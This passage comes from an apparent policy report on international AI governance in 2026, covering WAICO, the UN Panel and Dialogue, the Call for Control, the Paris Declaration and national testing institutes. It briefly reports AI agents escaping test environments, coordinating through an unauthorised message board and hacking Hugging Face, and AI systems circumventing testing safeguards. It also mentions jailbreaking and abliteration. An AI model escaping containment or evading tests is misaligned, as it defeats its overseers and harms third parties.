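The training pledge amounts to 1,000 places a year. If the other 37 founding members shared them equally and no one else took part, each would receive about 27 a year. The pledge does not mention evaluation. Training 27 officials to read evaluation reports critically would help a small government, but a course on using AI in farming would not teach them to judge whether a model is dangerous. Blablová thinks that WAICO so far looks mostly like a way to group together work that China already does with individual countries.

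### Representation and Chinese influence

Supporters of WAICO argue that most countries have had little say in how others govern AI. Xi presented the organisation as an answer to the Global South. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table" and that a handful of countries or companies could not govern the technology. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading institution. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper 经济日报, argued that developing countries are seriously under-represented and that governance remains fragmented.

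China has an interest in making this argument, but the gap is real. The Network has ten members and no published way for others to join. WAICO is open to any state, and SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that its first 37 signatories cover nearly half of the world's land and population. SESEC adds that most of them have limited technical capabilities. A seat on the Council would let them vote on standards, but they would need trained people to judge which ones to support.

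Michael Caster, who leads the China programme at the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, fears that WAICO will make China's approach to AI governance seem normal. In the CEIAS collection, he describes that approach as state control of information, largely unconstrained by human rights law. He argues that WAICO can have this effect without replacing other bodies, as long as officials train there, absorb Chinese practices and then promote them in more influential forums. He also concedes that China's bid for leadership is so far more aspiration than impact.

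SESEC is less certain and leaves open whether WAICO will lead to genuine pluralism or, in practice, to the adoption of Chinese-led standards. Magliveras believes that AI needs global regulation and that the UN has failed to provide it, but still describes WAICO as one state's project.

The agreement supports Caster's account of how influence would work more than it supports a simple fear of Chinese control. China has one of 38 votes, but it also hosts the headquarters, ratified the agreement early and offers training places, and its companies make many of the strongest models available to members. Alicia García Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at the bank Natixis, also sees a commercial strategy, in which Chinese companies make open models the global default, especially where cost matters most. She doubts that this will be profitable, because no company can charge much for a model that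 anyone can download. If she is right, the companies may struggle to keep funding the open models, which are WAICO's most attractive offer.

Members may still judge the exchange worthwhile. Blablová notes that American policy on foreign access to frontier models has changed quickly and confusingly, which makes China look like the steadier partner. She also sees a possible safety benefit. Studies have found that some leading Chinese models are easier to jailbreak (trick past their safeguards) than comparable Western ones. If WAICO encouraged its members to demand stricter tests before adopting those models, many countries without an institute of their own would be safer. The agreement permits this, but the first programme does not include it.

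## United Nations bodies and government declarations on frontier AI

WAICO's founders promised to support the United Nations, which already had two AI bodies, a scientific panel and an annual forum for governments. Neither tests models. In the autumn of 2026, two groups of leaders called for stronger evaluation of frontier models but did not create an organisation to carry it out.

### Resolution 79/325

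In September 2024 the UN's member states agreed to set up both bodies as part of the Global Digital Compact, a wider agreement on digital policy. The UN General Assembly settled the details in Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General invites applications against published criteria and recommends 40 candidates to the General Assembly, which appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff cannot serve. Members must keep disclosing conflicts of interest after they join. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

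The Panel's main task is to write an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it may add shorter briefs on single themes. It works by "synthesizing and analysing existing research", so it depends on what others test and publish. The resolution gives it no right to see a model or a company's records, and it cannot use results that a national institute keeps secret.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss seven subjects, including safe and trustworthy AI systems, human rights, open-source models and the compatibility of national rules. Two co-chairs choose the main topics and write their own summary afterwards, which does not commit any state to anything.

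Both bodies deal only with civilian AI. This restriction is less of a problem for the Panel than for WAICO, because the Panel only reviews published research. Neither body has its own budget. The UN funds them from existing resources and from voluntary contributions, which it must make public.

Their future is also uncertain, because the Assembly may reconsider their terms when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The first Panel members serve until February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. States could therefore change the Panel's task, or end the Panel, 17 months before its first members are due to leave.

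### The February 2026 vote

The consensus ended when the Assembly voted on the panel's members. On 12 February 2026 it appointed all 40 by 117 votes to 2, according to *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote.

Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the American mission, told the Assembly that "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate". She said her government would not cede authority to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also complained that the selection had not been transparent.

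The complaint about authority makes more sense as a warning about what might come next than as a criticism of the Panel, which may not make recommendations and so can hardly dictate policy. In September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

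The complaint about how the Panel's members were selected has more merit. There were over 2,600 candidates for 40 places. Three UN bodies reviewed them, and one of those bodies, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, now coordinates the Panel's secretariat. The Secretary-General had to publish his criteria, but the resolution did not require him to explain why these 40 people met them best.

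Despite American opposition, the Panel includes the Americans Vipin Kumar, who works on data mining and high-performance computing, and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist. Ukraine abstained because it objected to a Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. Some governments evidently still care a great deal about members' nationality, even though each member has, according to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), promised not to take instructions from any government.

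### What the Panel has reported

The members first met in March 2026 and released that preliminary report on 1 July. It covers seven domains, including the science of AI, economics, security, human rights and child safety. The United Nations (2026) presented it as a foundation for the first full report, due in 2027.

Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, co-chairs the Panel with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. She called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" at the launch, according to an automatic UN transcript. She explained that forty people from different backgrounds had to agree, and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. A report written this way is unlikely to exaggerate, but it may leave out an early warning that only a few members find convincing.

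The Panel found that evaluation methods are underdeveloped and that the institutions needed for independent assessment "remain embryonic". Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and most of that expertise is in the places where companies build AI. The Panel also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late to act. National institutes could have reported much of this themselves, but a government that distrusts the American or British institute may accept it more readily from scientists whom the General Assembly appointed.

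At the launch, a reporter for Al Jazeera asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. The co-chairs replied that recommendations would politicise their work and damage their ability to provide evidence. They wanted a report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". They said states would do the prescribing at the Dialogue in Geneva the following week.

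The thematic briefs let the Panel respond faster than an annual report would. In September it described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the Panel has no power to investigate such incidents, so its briefs on them can cover only what the companies and other researchers disclose.

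### The first Dialogue and the Security Council

More than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states attended the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that the meeting had called for a new system of global governance. The Dialogue's formal result was only an 18-page summary by its co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). States made no prescriptions, although the Panel's co-chairs had left that task to them.

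One division was over human rights. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to be grounded in human rights law. The legal scholars found no mention of human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries. Omitting human rights from a short statement is weak evidence of opposition, especially in Japan's case, but it suggests that they were not a priority for everyone.

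Far more states were interested in access to AI technology, and the scholars think it is the subject on which the UN could obtain commitments. They also found very little in the statements about a forum to keep AI development from endangering peace or security. Access and security can conflict. Anthropic's restriction on access to Claude Mythos Preview may have been sensible on security grounds, but a government that had gone to Geneva to ask for access could reasonably see it as exclusion.

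The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must consult governments and seek agreement on "common understandings on priority areas" in time for the September 2027 review. The first Dialogue's co-chairs recorded that states still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). South Korea belongs to the Network and could put model evaluation on the agenda, but any agreement all states accept is likely to be general.

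Unlike the Dialogue, the Security Council can bind states. On 23 September 2026 France, which held the presidency, convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI is a matter of international security because it gives more people access to dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. A binding decision on testing seems unlikely soon, because the United States and China can both veto a resolution and Kratsios gave his warning against global governance at this meeting.

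### The Panel and the International AI Safety Report

Another international group had summarised the science of AI before the Panel did. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) traces its series to a mandate from the governments that met at Bletchley in 2023. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated a member of a group that advises the writers. More than 100 experts contributed under Bengio's leadership and had full discretion over the content.

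At the UN, by contrast, governments approve the people who write the report. The Panel's members control the text, and the staff who help draft it answer to them on matters of substance.

The Panel and the Safety Report are funded from different sources. The Panel's secretariat says the Panel could not have worked without contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic funder. There is little reason to suspect favouritism in the three governments having nationals on the Panel, since 34 others do too. A more practical concern is that the Panel depends on a handful of donors, any of which could stop giving. The British government commissioned the Safety Report and provides its secretariat through the AI Security Institute.

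| | UN Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Bletchley summit, 2023 |
| Choice of authors | General Assembly appoints them from the Secretary-General's list | Chair leads independent experts; governments nominate advisers |
| Size | 40 members | More than 100 contributors |
| Support | Three governments, one philanthropic fund and UN staff | British secretariat |
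| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI across society | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI |
| Own tests of models | None | None |

Neither group recommends specific policies. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) states this about the Safety Report, to which Australia nominated an adviser.

The Panel and the Safety Report partly duplicate each other. Both cover what frontier models can do, how criminals might misuse them and whether people can keep control of them, and Bengio has a leading role in both. When they reach the same conclusion, it is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because both draw on much of the same research. The Panel also examines jobs, culture and education, which would make it more useful to a ministry planning to put AI in schools. The narrower Safety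 Report would probably be more useful to an official who needs to know how far to trust a cyber test.

This duplication does less harm than duplication among testers might. Producing two summaries of the science takes up experts' time, but it doesn't let a developer choose who tests its models.

### The OECD's reporting framework

In 2023 the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI, through the Hiroshima process. In February 2025 the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, launched a framework for companies to report on how they apply the code. Each company answers a common questionnaire about how it identifies risks, tests and secures its systems, and handles incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

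The OECD does not test the models. If two companies both report that they hire outsiders to attack a model before release, one may have given a skilled team two months and the other two people a weekend. The common questions make it easier to compare what companies say they do, but the answers cannot show how dangerous a model is. A company that gives a false answer in public does risk some damage to its reputation.

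### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The leaders who issued the Call for Control on 21 September 2026 wanted more than self-reporting. They wrote that AI systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The text, which the President of the Republic of Finland published, contains three demands, each for a different audience:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess risks.
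- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution.

The leaders addressed their first demand to companies, and none of them promised a law. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the demand as a call for mandatory testing before release, which is the natural reading, but without a law a company could drop the testing by changing its own rules. The demand for sufficient access is more useful, because the depth of access limits what any test can find.

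The proposed institution would set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a measured level of ability that triggers a required action, in this case a meeting. Suppose states agreed to meet once a model could complete a simulated attack on a company half the time. A model that succeeds in 30% of single attempts would fall below that threshold, but it would easily exceed it if the evaluator allowed ten attempts and counted at least one success as a pass. States would have to agree on the method as well as the number, and someone would need access to the model before release to measure it.

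"Enable verification" is also ambiguous. It could mean international inspectors with access to developers' systems, or an office that publishes methods and trains national institutes to use them. The office would be much cheaper and much easier for governments to accept. In Stanciuc's paraphrase, the new body verifies compliance itself, which goes further than the leaders did.

The 22 leaders who signed asked UN members only to "explore" the idea and set no deadline. They did not define a frontier model, a serious incident or any threshold. This vagueness probably helped them agree despite their very different interests. Neither the United States nor China signed, and an institution without those two countries would have trouble getting access to most frontier models before release.

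### The Paris Declaration

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, developers joined governments in signing the Paris Declaration. This was an important advance on the Call, which made demands of companies but did not include any. However, the declaration's wording on evaluation is weaker than the Call's. The text on Government.nl does not mention testing before deployment or the access evaluators need.

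The signatories organised their promises under three headings: evaluation, accountability and information sharing. Some are much firmer than others.

| Subject | Promise | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation framework | Establish a common framework with shared standards, tools and methods | Firm, without a date |
| Publication | Publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository | Firm, without a definition of "non-sensitive" |
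| Disclosure | Developers will disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Firm |
| Shutdown | Developers will put in place ways to stop models within their control, including during training | Firm |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer confidential channels for raising concerns | Firm |
| Safety standards | Ensure strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise | Firm, but only where such standards exist |
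| Independent evaluation | Developers will support it | Qualified by appropriateness, the level of risk and existing practice |
| Incident alerts | Recognise the value of stronger reporting and explore whether a new mechanism would help | Qualified |
| Liability | Governments recognise the need for clear legal responsibility after large-scale damage | Qualified |

Developers limited their promise on independent evaluation to what is "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" and proportionate to the risk. A company that already works with a national institute can continue as before, and one that has never let outsiders test its models could argue that this is its existing practice. Elsewhere in the text, all the signatories commit to credible third-party evaluation as part of meeting national standards, and a government could quote this commitment when pressing a developer. The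 softer wording was probably needed to get companies to sign.

The promise on incidents is also weaker in the details than in the heading, which commits everyone to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". The signatories call rapid alerts essential, but they agree only to recognise the value of better reporting and to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They identify useful material to share, including serious cyber incidents, failures to control AI and early signs of serious harm. However, they don't set a deadline for reporting or decide who would receive the reports, and a working alert system would need both.

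The shared repository could improve comparability more than anything else in the Declaration. The signatories suggest it might hold test protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and the results of stress tests. If they also published the prompts, number of attempts and scoring rules behind each result, an institute in a third country could see why two scores differed. However, developers train models on text from the internet, so test questions in a public repository could end up in training data. Later models would then score well on them without being more capable.

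The signatories also recognise the role that the Network "can play" in making methods and results more comparable and more accessible to countries in different regions. This is useful political support for work the Network has already started, but it gives the Network no new task, money or authority. Institutes whose governments did not sign have made no promise to publish anything. The Declaration does not mention WAICO or the UN Panel.

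The developers promised shutdown mechanisms only for operations "within their control", and a company cannot switch off copies of a public-weight model that others have downloaded. The signatories acknowledge the danger of abliteration, a technique that edits a model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. They want to address this danger while keeping the benefits of open models for research and safety, but they do not explain how.

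### The proposed Manchester Compact

Britain signed the Paris Declaration but not the Call for Control. Stanciuc reported in September that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of the world's major economies. On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* that Britain would seek the agreement as a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

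The G20 is a sensible place to try this, because the United States, China, France, India and Japan all belong to it and none of them signed the Call. But its members normally act by consensus, and their declarations are not legally binding. All members might accept a general principle that humans must keep control of AI. Independent checks will be harder to agree on, because the American government opposes anything that looks like global governance and each government would want to know who did the checking.

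*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. A parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September. If he keeps to that sequence, Britain will spend 2027 asking other countries to accept independent checks while its own AI Security Institute still needs developers' permission to test their unreleased models.

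## Membership records: who belongs and who is missing

The governments that Britain hopes to bring together in 2027 have so far joined different groups. Together, the records of the Network, WAICO, the Call for Control and the Paris Declaration list 60 states and the European Union, but no state appears in all four.

### The four lists

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science names its ten members in its July 2026 guide, *Best Practice*. The same ten launched the Network in November 2024.

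WAICO grew much faster, from the 29 signatories in Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) to the 37 that SESEC named on 7 August. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names the eight that signed in between. The ministry gave a total of 38 in November, but its spokesman did not name the additional country in Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), and its identity remains unclear. The counts below therefore use the 37 named states, and the missing country could raise any of them by at most one.

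Counts of the Call's signatories also differ. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives 22 leaders from 20 countries on 21 September. A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the European Commission. Another country may have joined overnight, since the Call was still open to other leaders. It is just as likely that Stanciuc mistook the number of leaders for the number of countries. Without the Commission's president, the list has 21 leaders, but they represent 20 countries because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed.

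| List | Date of count | Number | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | July 2026 | 9 states and the EU | Australia, Canada, European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| WAICO signatories | 7 August 2026 | 37 states (38 by November) | **Asia, including Russia (16):** Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam. **Africa (13):** Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia. **Latin America and the Caribbean (5):** Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela. **Europe (3):** Belarus, Georgia, Serbia |
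| Call for Control | 21 September 2026 | 20 states and the European Commission | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, European Commission, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Paris Declaration, governments | 9 November 2026 | 9 states | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
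| Paris Declaration, companies | 9 November 2026 | 9 companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia |

### Who is on more than one list

The next table compares the government lists in pairs. The EU counts as one member, and the Commission president's signature on the Call counts as the EU's.

| Pair of lists | On both | Names |
|---|---|---|
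| Network and WAICO | 1 | Kenya |
| Network and Call | 5 | Australia, Canada, EU, Kenya, Singapore |
| Network and Paris | 4 | Canada, France, Japan, United Kingdom |
| WAICO and Call | 3 | Kazakhstan, Kenya, South Africa |
| WAICO and Paris | 0 | None |
| Call and Paris | 5 | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway |

The four government lists have 77 entries (10 + 37 + 21 + 9). Kenya and Canada are on three lists each, and 12 others are on two. Removing the 16 repeats leaves 61 names (60 states and the EU).

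Of WAICO's 37 named signatories, 34 are on no other list. This is weaker evidence of a division into two camps than it may seem, because the Network has published no way for states to apply. The Call was open, and three WAICO states signed it, evidently without being made to choose between the two. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, spoke at the Shanghai conference in July, when his country signed the WAICO agreement, and he signed the Call two months later. South Africa and Kenya also signed both.

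The countries that signed the Call are also a less Western group than its organisers. Of the 20 signatories, 7 are in Africa, the Gulf or elsewhere in Asia, counting Türkiye. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) fairly describes the organisers as a club of Western presidents and prime ministers.

Eight of the Network's ten members signed at least one of the two declarations. The United States and South Korea signed neither.

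### Counting the European Union

The EU has one seat in the Network, but it can also be counted as its 27 member states. Adding the 8 non-EU members gives a total of 35, with France counted only once even though it also has its own seat. By this count, the Network is almost as large as WAICO, which includes neither the EU nor any of its member states.

The effect on the overlap with the Call is larger, because eight EU countries signed the Call themselves and the Commission's president signed too.

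| How to count the EU | Network | Call | On both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member on each list | 10 | 21 | 5 |
| 27 states in the Network, only named states on the Call | 35 | 20 | 12 |
| 27 states on both lists | 35 | 39 | 31 |

The same signatures therefore give an overlap of 50%, 34% or 89% of the Network, depending on the counting method. The highest figure is misleading because it counts France as a signatory of the Call, although Stanciuc lists it among the countries that had not signed. A Commission president can support a political appeal without committing every EU government to it.

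Whether to count the EU as one member or as 27 countries depends on the purpose of the count. One is closer to the truth for measuring testing capacity, because the EU's seat represents a single institution and does not bring in 27 laboratories. Twenty-seven is more reasonable for counting the countries served, because the Commission's powers over developers apply across the EU and its findings could protect people in every member state.

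Even if the EU counts as all its member states, the four lists cover only 78 of the UN's 193 members. The other 115 include Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and Argentina. Some of them may use the Network's public guide or buy models that a national institute has tested, but they belong to none of the four groups.

### Members and developers

Most developers of frontier models are in the United States and China. The United States belongs to the Network and has not signed the WAICO agreement, while China founded WAICO and is not in the Network. Neither government signed the Call or the Paris Declaration. Both have a seat in the UN's Global Dialogue.

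Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in Paris even though the US government did not. These companies control access to their unreleased models, so a promise from OpenAI may be more useful to an evaluator than a signature from a country with no developers.

However, the count of nine companies overstates how much of the frontier the Declaration covers. Anthropic and OpenAI build frontier models, but Black Forest Labs is known for generating images and Synthesia for generating video, and Hugging Face mainly hosts models that others have made.

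The list on Government.nl has several large gaps:

- Google DeepMind is missing, although it has its headquarters in London and the British government signed.
- Meta and xAI are missing too.
- There is no Chinese company, so Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are all absent.

Google DeepMind and xAI had already signed voluntary testing agreements with the American centre in May, so these absences do not prove that the companies refuse to let outsiders test their models. Some of the absent companies' staff are also worried about the pace of development. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow development if necessary. They included Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan, though employees' signatures do not commit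 their employers.

The absence of some Chinese companies leaves a different gap. To test an unreleased Chinese model, one of the Network's institutes would need the consent of a company that has made no promise in Paris and is based in a country outside the Network. WAICO includes China but so far has no testers.

### Why states join or stay out

American officials have said they want the Network to serve American interests, and at the UN they have rejected international authority over AI. These positions explain why the United States belongs to the Network, a technical group with no formal powers, but has stayed out of a Chinese-led organisation and a Call that proposes a new institution. They explain less well why it did not sign the Paris text, because that text creates no institution and makes only mild promises.

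Foreign leaders who spoke to Zeff and colleagues suspected another motive. They considered the United States reluctant to address the risks of a technology that is driving its stock market and economic growth. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said he hears from President Trump that only beating China matters. That is a critic's summary of the American position, but it is consistent with NIST's stated aim of countering authoritarian influence through the Network.

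China presented its plan for WAICO in 2025 but did not secure formal approval, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. In his July 2026 speech, which BRICS Africa Channel published in full, President Xi Jinping argued that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He said that closing the gap in access would prevent new historical injustice. He also opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI or putting one country's security above others', probably referring to American limits on exports of advanced chips.

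Xi and the Call's signatories agree on its central principle. He wanted AI to be "always under human control", and the Call says much the same. The chair's statement from the Shanghai conference also called on leading companies to develop AI prudently and put guardrails on their models. If China objects to the Call, it is therefore more likely to object to independent evaluators having access to Chinese companies, or to an international body that verifies compliance. The Shanghai statement also expressed concern about the fragmentation of AI governance, although 29 states had signed up to another organisation the day before.

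Kenya joined the initiatives it could. By signing the Call, President William Ruto endorsed access for countries in every region to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation", which is one official indication of what his government wants. Kenya's three memberships fit that aim in different ways. The Network develops test methods, WAICO offers a route to training and technology, and the Call gives political support to evaluation. None of them requires Kenya to give up another, and the direct cost is small, although WAICO will charge contributions once it starts work. None of the three guarantees Kenya a share of test results.

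Seven of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have signed the WAICO agreement. Singapore chose the Network and the Call instead, and the Philippines, Thailand and Timor-Leste are on none of the lists.

The Network's members wrote in their guide that they want shared ways of understanding AI in order to "build trust and support confident adoption". That aim helps explain why Singapore, a small trading country that uses many models built elsewhere, is a member. The guide also refers evaluators to a Singaporean starter kit for testing applications and to Moonshot, a Singaporean testing tool unrelated to the Chinese company of the same name, so Singapore is helping to write the methods that larger countries use. A country without technical staff would find it harder to gain as much from membership.

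India is on none of the four lists. Of the five countries that gave BRICS its name, only India is outside WAICO. Its rivalry with China is an obvious possible reason for that, and the Network has no published way for India to apply. Neither explains why India did not sign the Call, which was open to any leader. The lists include no explanation from the Indian government, which may simply want to stay free to deal with both sides. India still has a say at the UN and will have another at the G20 in 2027.

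Smaller states describe their gains mostly in terms of development. Ethiopia's innovation ministry said that joining WAICO reflects the country's commitment to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation on technology, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). The ministry also welcomed WAICO's aim of making AI beneficial, safe and fair. *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member* (Addamah, 2026) gives the same reasons. Almost any government could have offered them, and none concerns testing models.

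Such countries may still care about safety. South Africa's science minister, Blade Nzimande, signed the WAICO agreement during an official visit on which he also met his Chinese counterpart. In September President Cyril Ramaphosa signed the Call, which demands testing before release. South Africa seems to want technology from one group and assurance about that technology from another, which is sensible if both deliver.

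### Attendance, money and influence

Membership and attendance records do not always match. Three legal scholars counted participants from nearly 170 states at the UN's first Global Dialogue, which suggests that more than 20 member states were absent, although Brookings described it as the first international AI forum at which all 193 sat at the same table. Officials from many countries attended the Shanghai conference without their governments signing the WAICO agreement. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, spoke at the opening, but his country is not among the 37 named signatories.

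Money and staff are even harder to infer from membership lists. Dominica and China each count as one WAICO signatory, and Kenya and the United States each count as one member of the Network. WAICO has 38 signatories, but until it publishes a budget and a staff list, it could be a large technical organisation or just an annual meeting.

Influence often comes from contacts that membership records don't include. Støre told Zeff and colleagues that he had texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, to invite him to join the Call. Carney replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." At around the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with President Emmanuel Macron on a French island off Newfoundland. Macron's government was then pressing the Security Council to take up AI, and in November it brought governments and companies together in Paris. But France did not sign the Call, so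 the list of signatories does not show its role in that autumn's diplomacy.

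## What national institutes have tested, and with what powers

The international bodies do no testing themselves, so they depend on results from national institutes, developers and private evaluators. The most important public testers of frontier AI are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the American centre CAISSI (called CAISI until 2026) and the European Commission's AI Office. The AI Office has by far the strongest legal powers. AISI cannot compel anyone, but it has published the most of the three.

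### Powers and resources

| | AISI (UK) | CAISI, now CAISSI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Research organisation inside a ministry | Centre within NIST, under the Commerce Department | The AI Act |
| Resources | About £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff in 2025 | Up to $10 million from Congress for its first year | Over 125 staff in 2025, only some of them working on frontier models |
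| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Tied to the EU market, with power to demand access |
| Main publications | Model evaluations, methods, tools, an incident report | Evaluations of Chinese models, draft methods | Guidelines and a code of practice |
| After a bad result | Advice to the developer and the public | Advice to the developer and other agencies | Orders to reduce risk or withdraw a model, and fines |

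In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. They point out that AISI depends on developers' goodwill because no law lets it demand a model.

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, says the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". The administration dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*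 (2026), and AISI regained access after 17 days.

In seventeen days, a company can release a model that AISI has never seen. The request may not fully explain why Anthropic did not submit its model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. The first was before the request became public, and it is unclear whether the American government was involved.

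AISI has not asked for stronger powers. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which AISI published the day after the American reversal became known, says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and invites developers to help establish best practice. AISI depends on developers giving it access voluntarily, so it has a reason to sound unthreatening.

CAISI's position is similar. According to NIST, CAISI's present task dates from June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to develop guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry write voluntary standards. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says CAISI's agreements with developers cover national security risks before release, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. The firm also says the British and European institutes have "direct oversight" of frontier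 models, which is true of the EU but not of Britain.

The federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as in the centre's new name, though some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). The evaluations described below appeared under the centre's older name.

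In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must run evaluations, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

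If a developer's documents leave doubts about a model, the Commission can evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including the source code. After a bad result, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. AISI and CAISI have none of these powers.

The Office's powers under the Act have limits. Models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act mostly covers models that companies place on the EU market, so it gives the Office much less power over models that companies keep internal. The Office also needs skilled people to use its right to evaluate models, and it has looked to contractors for part of that expertise.

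### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers and CAISI

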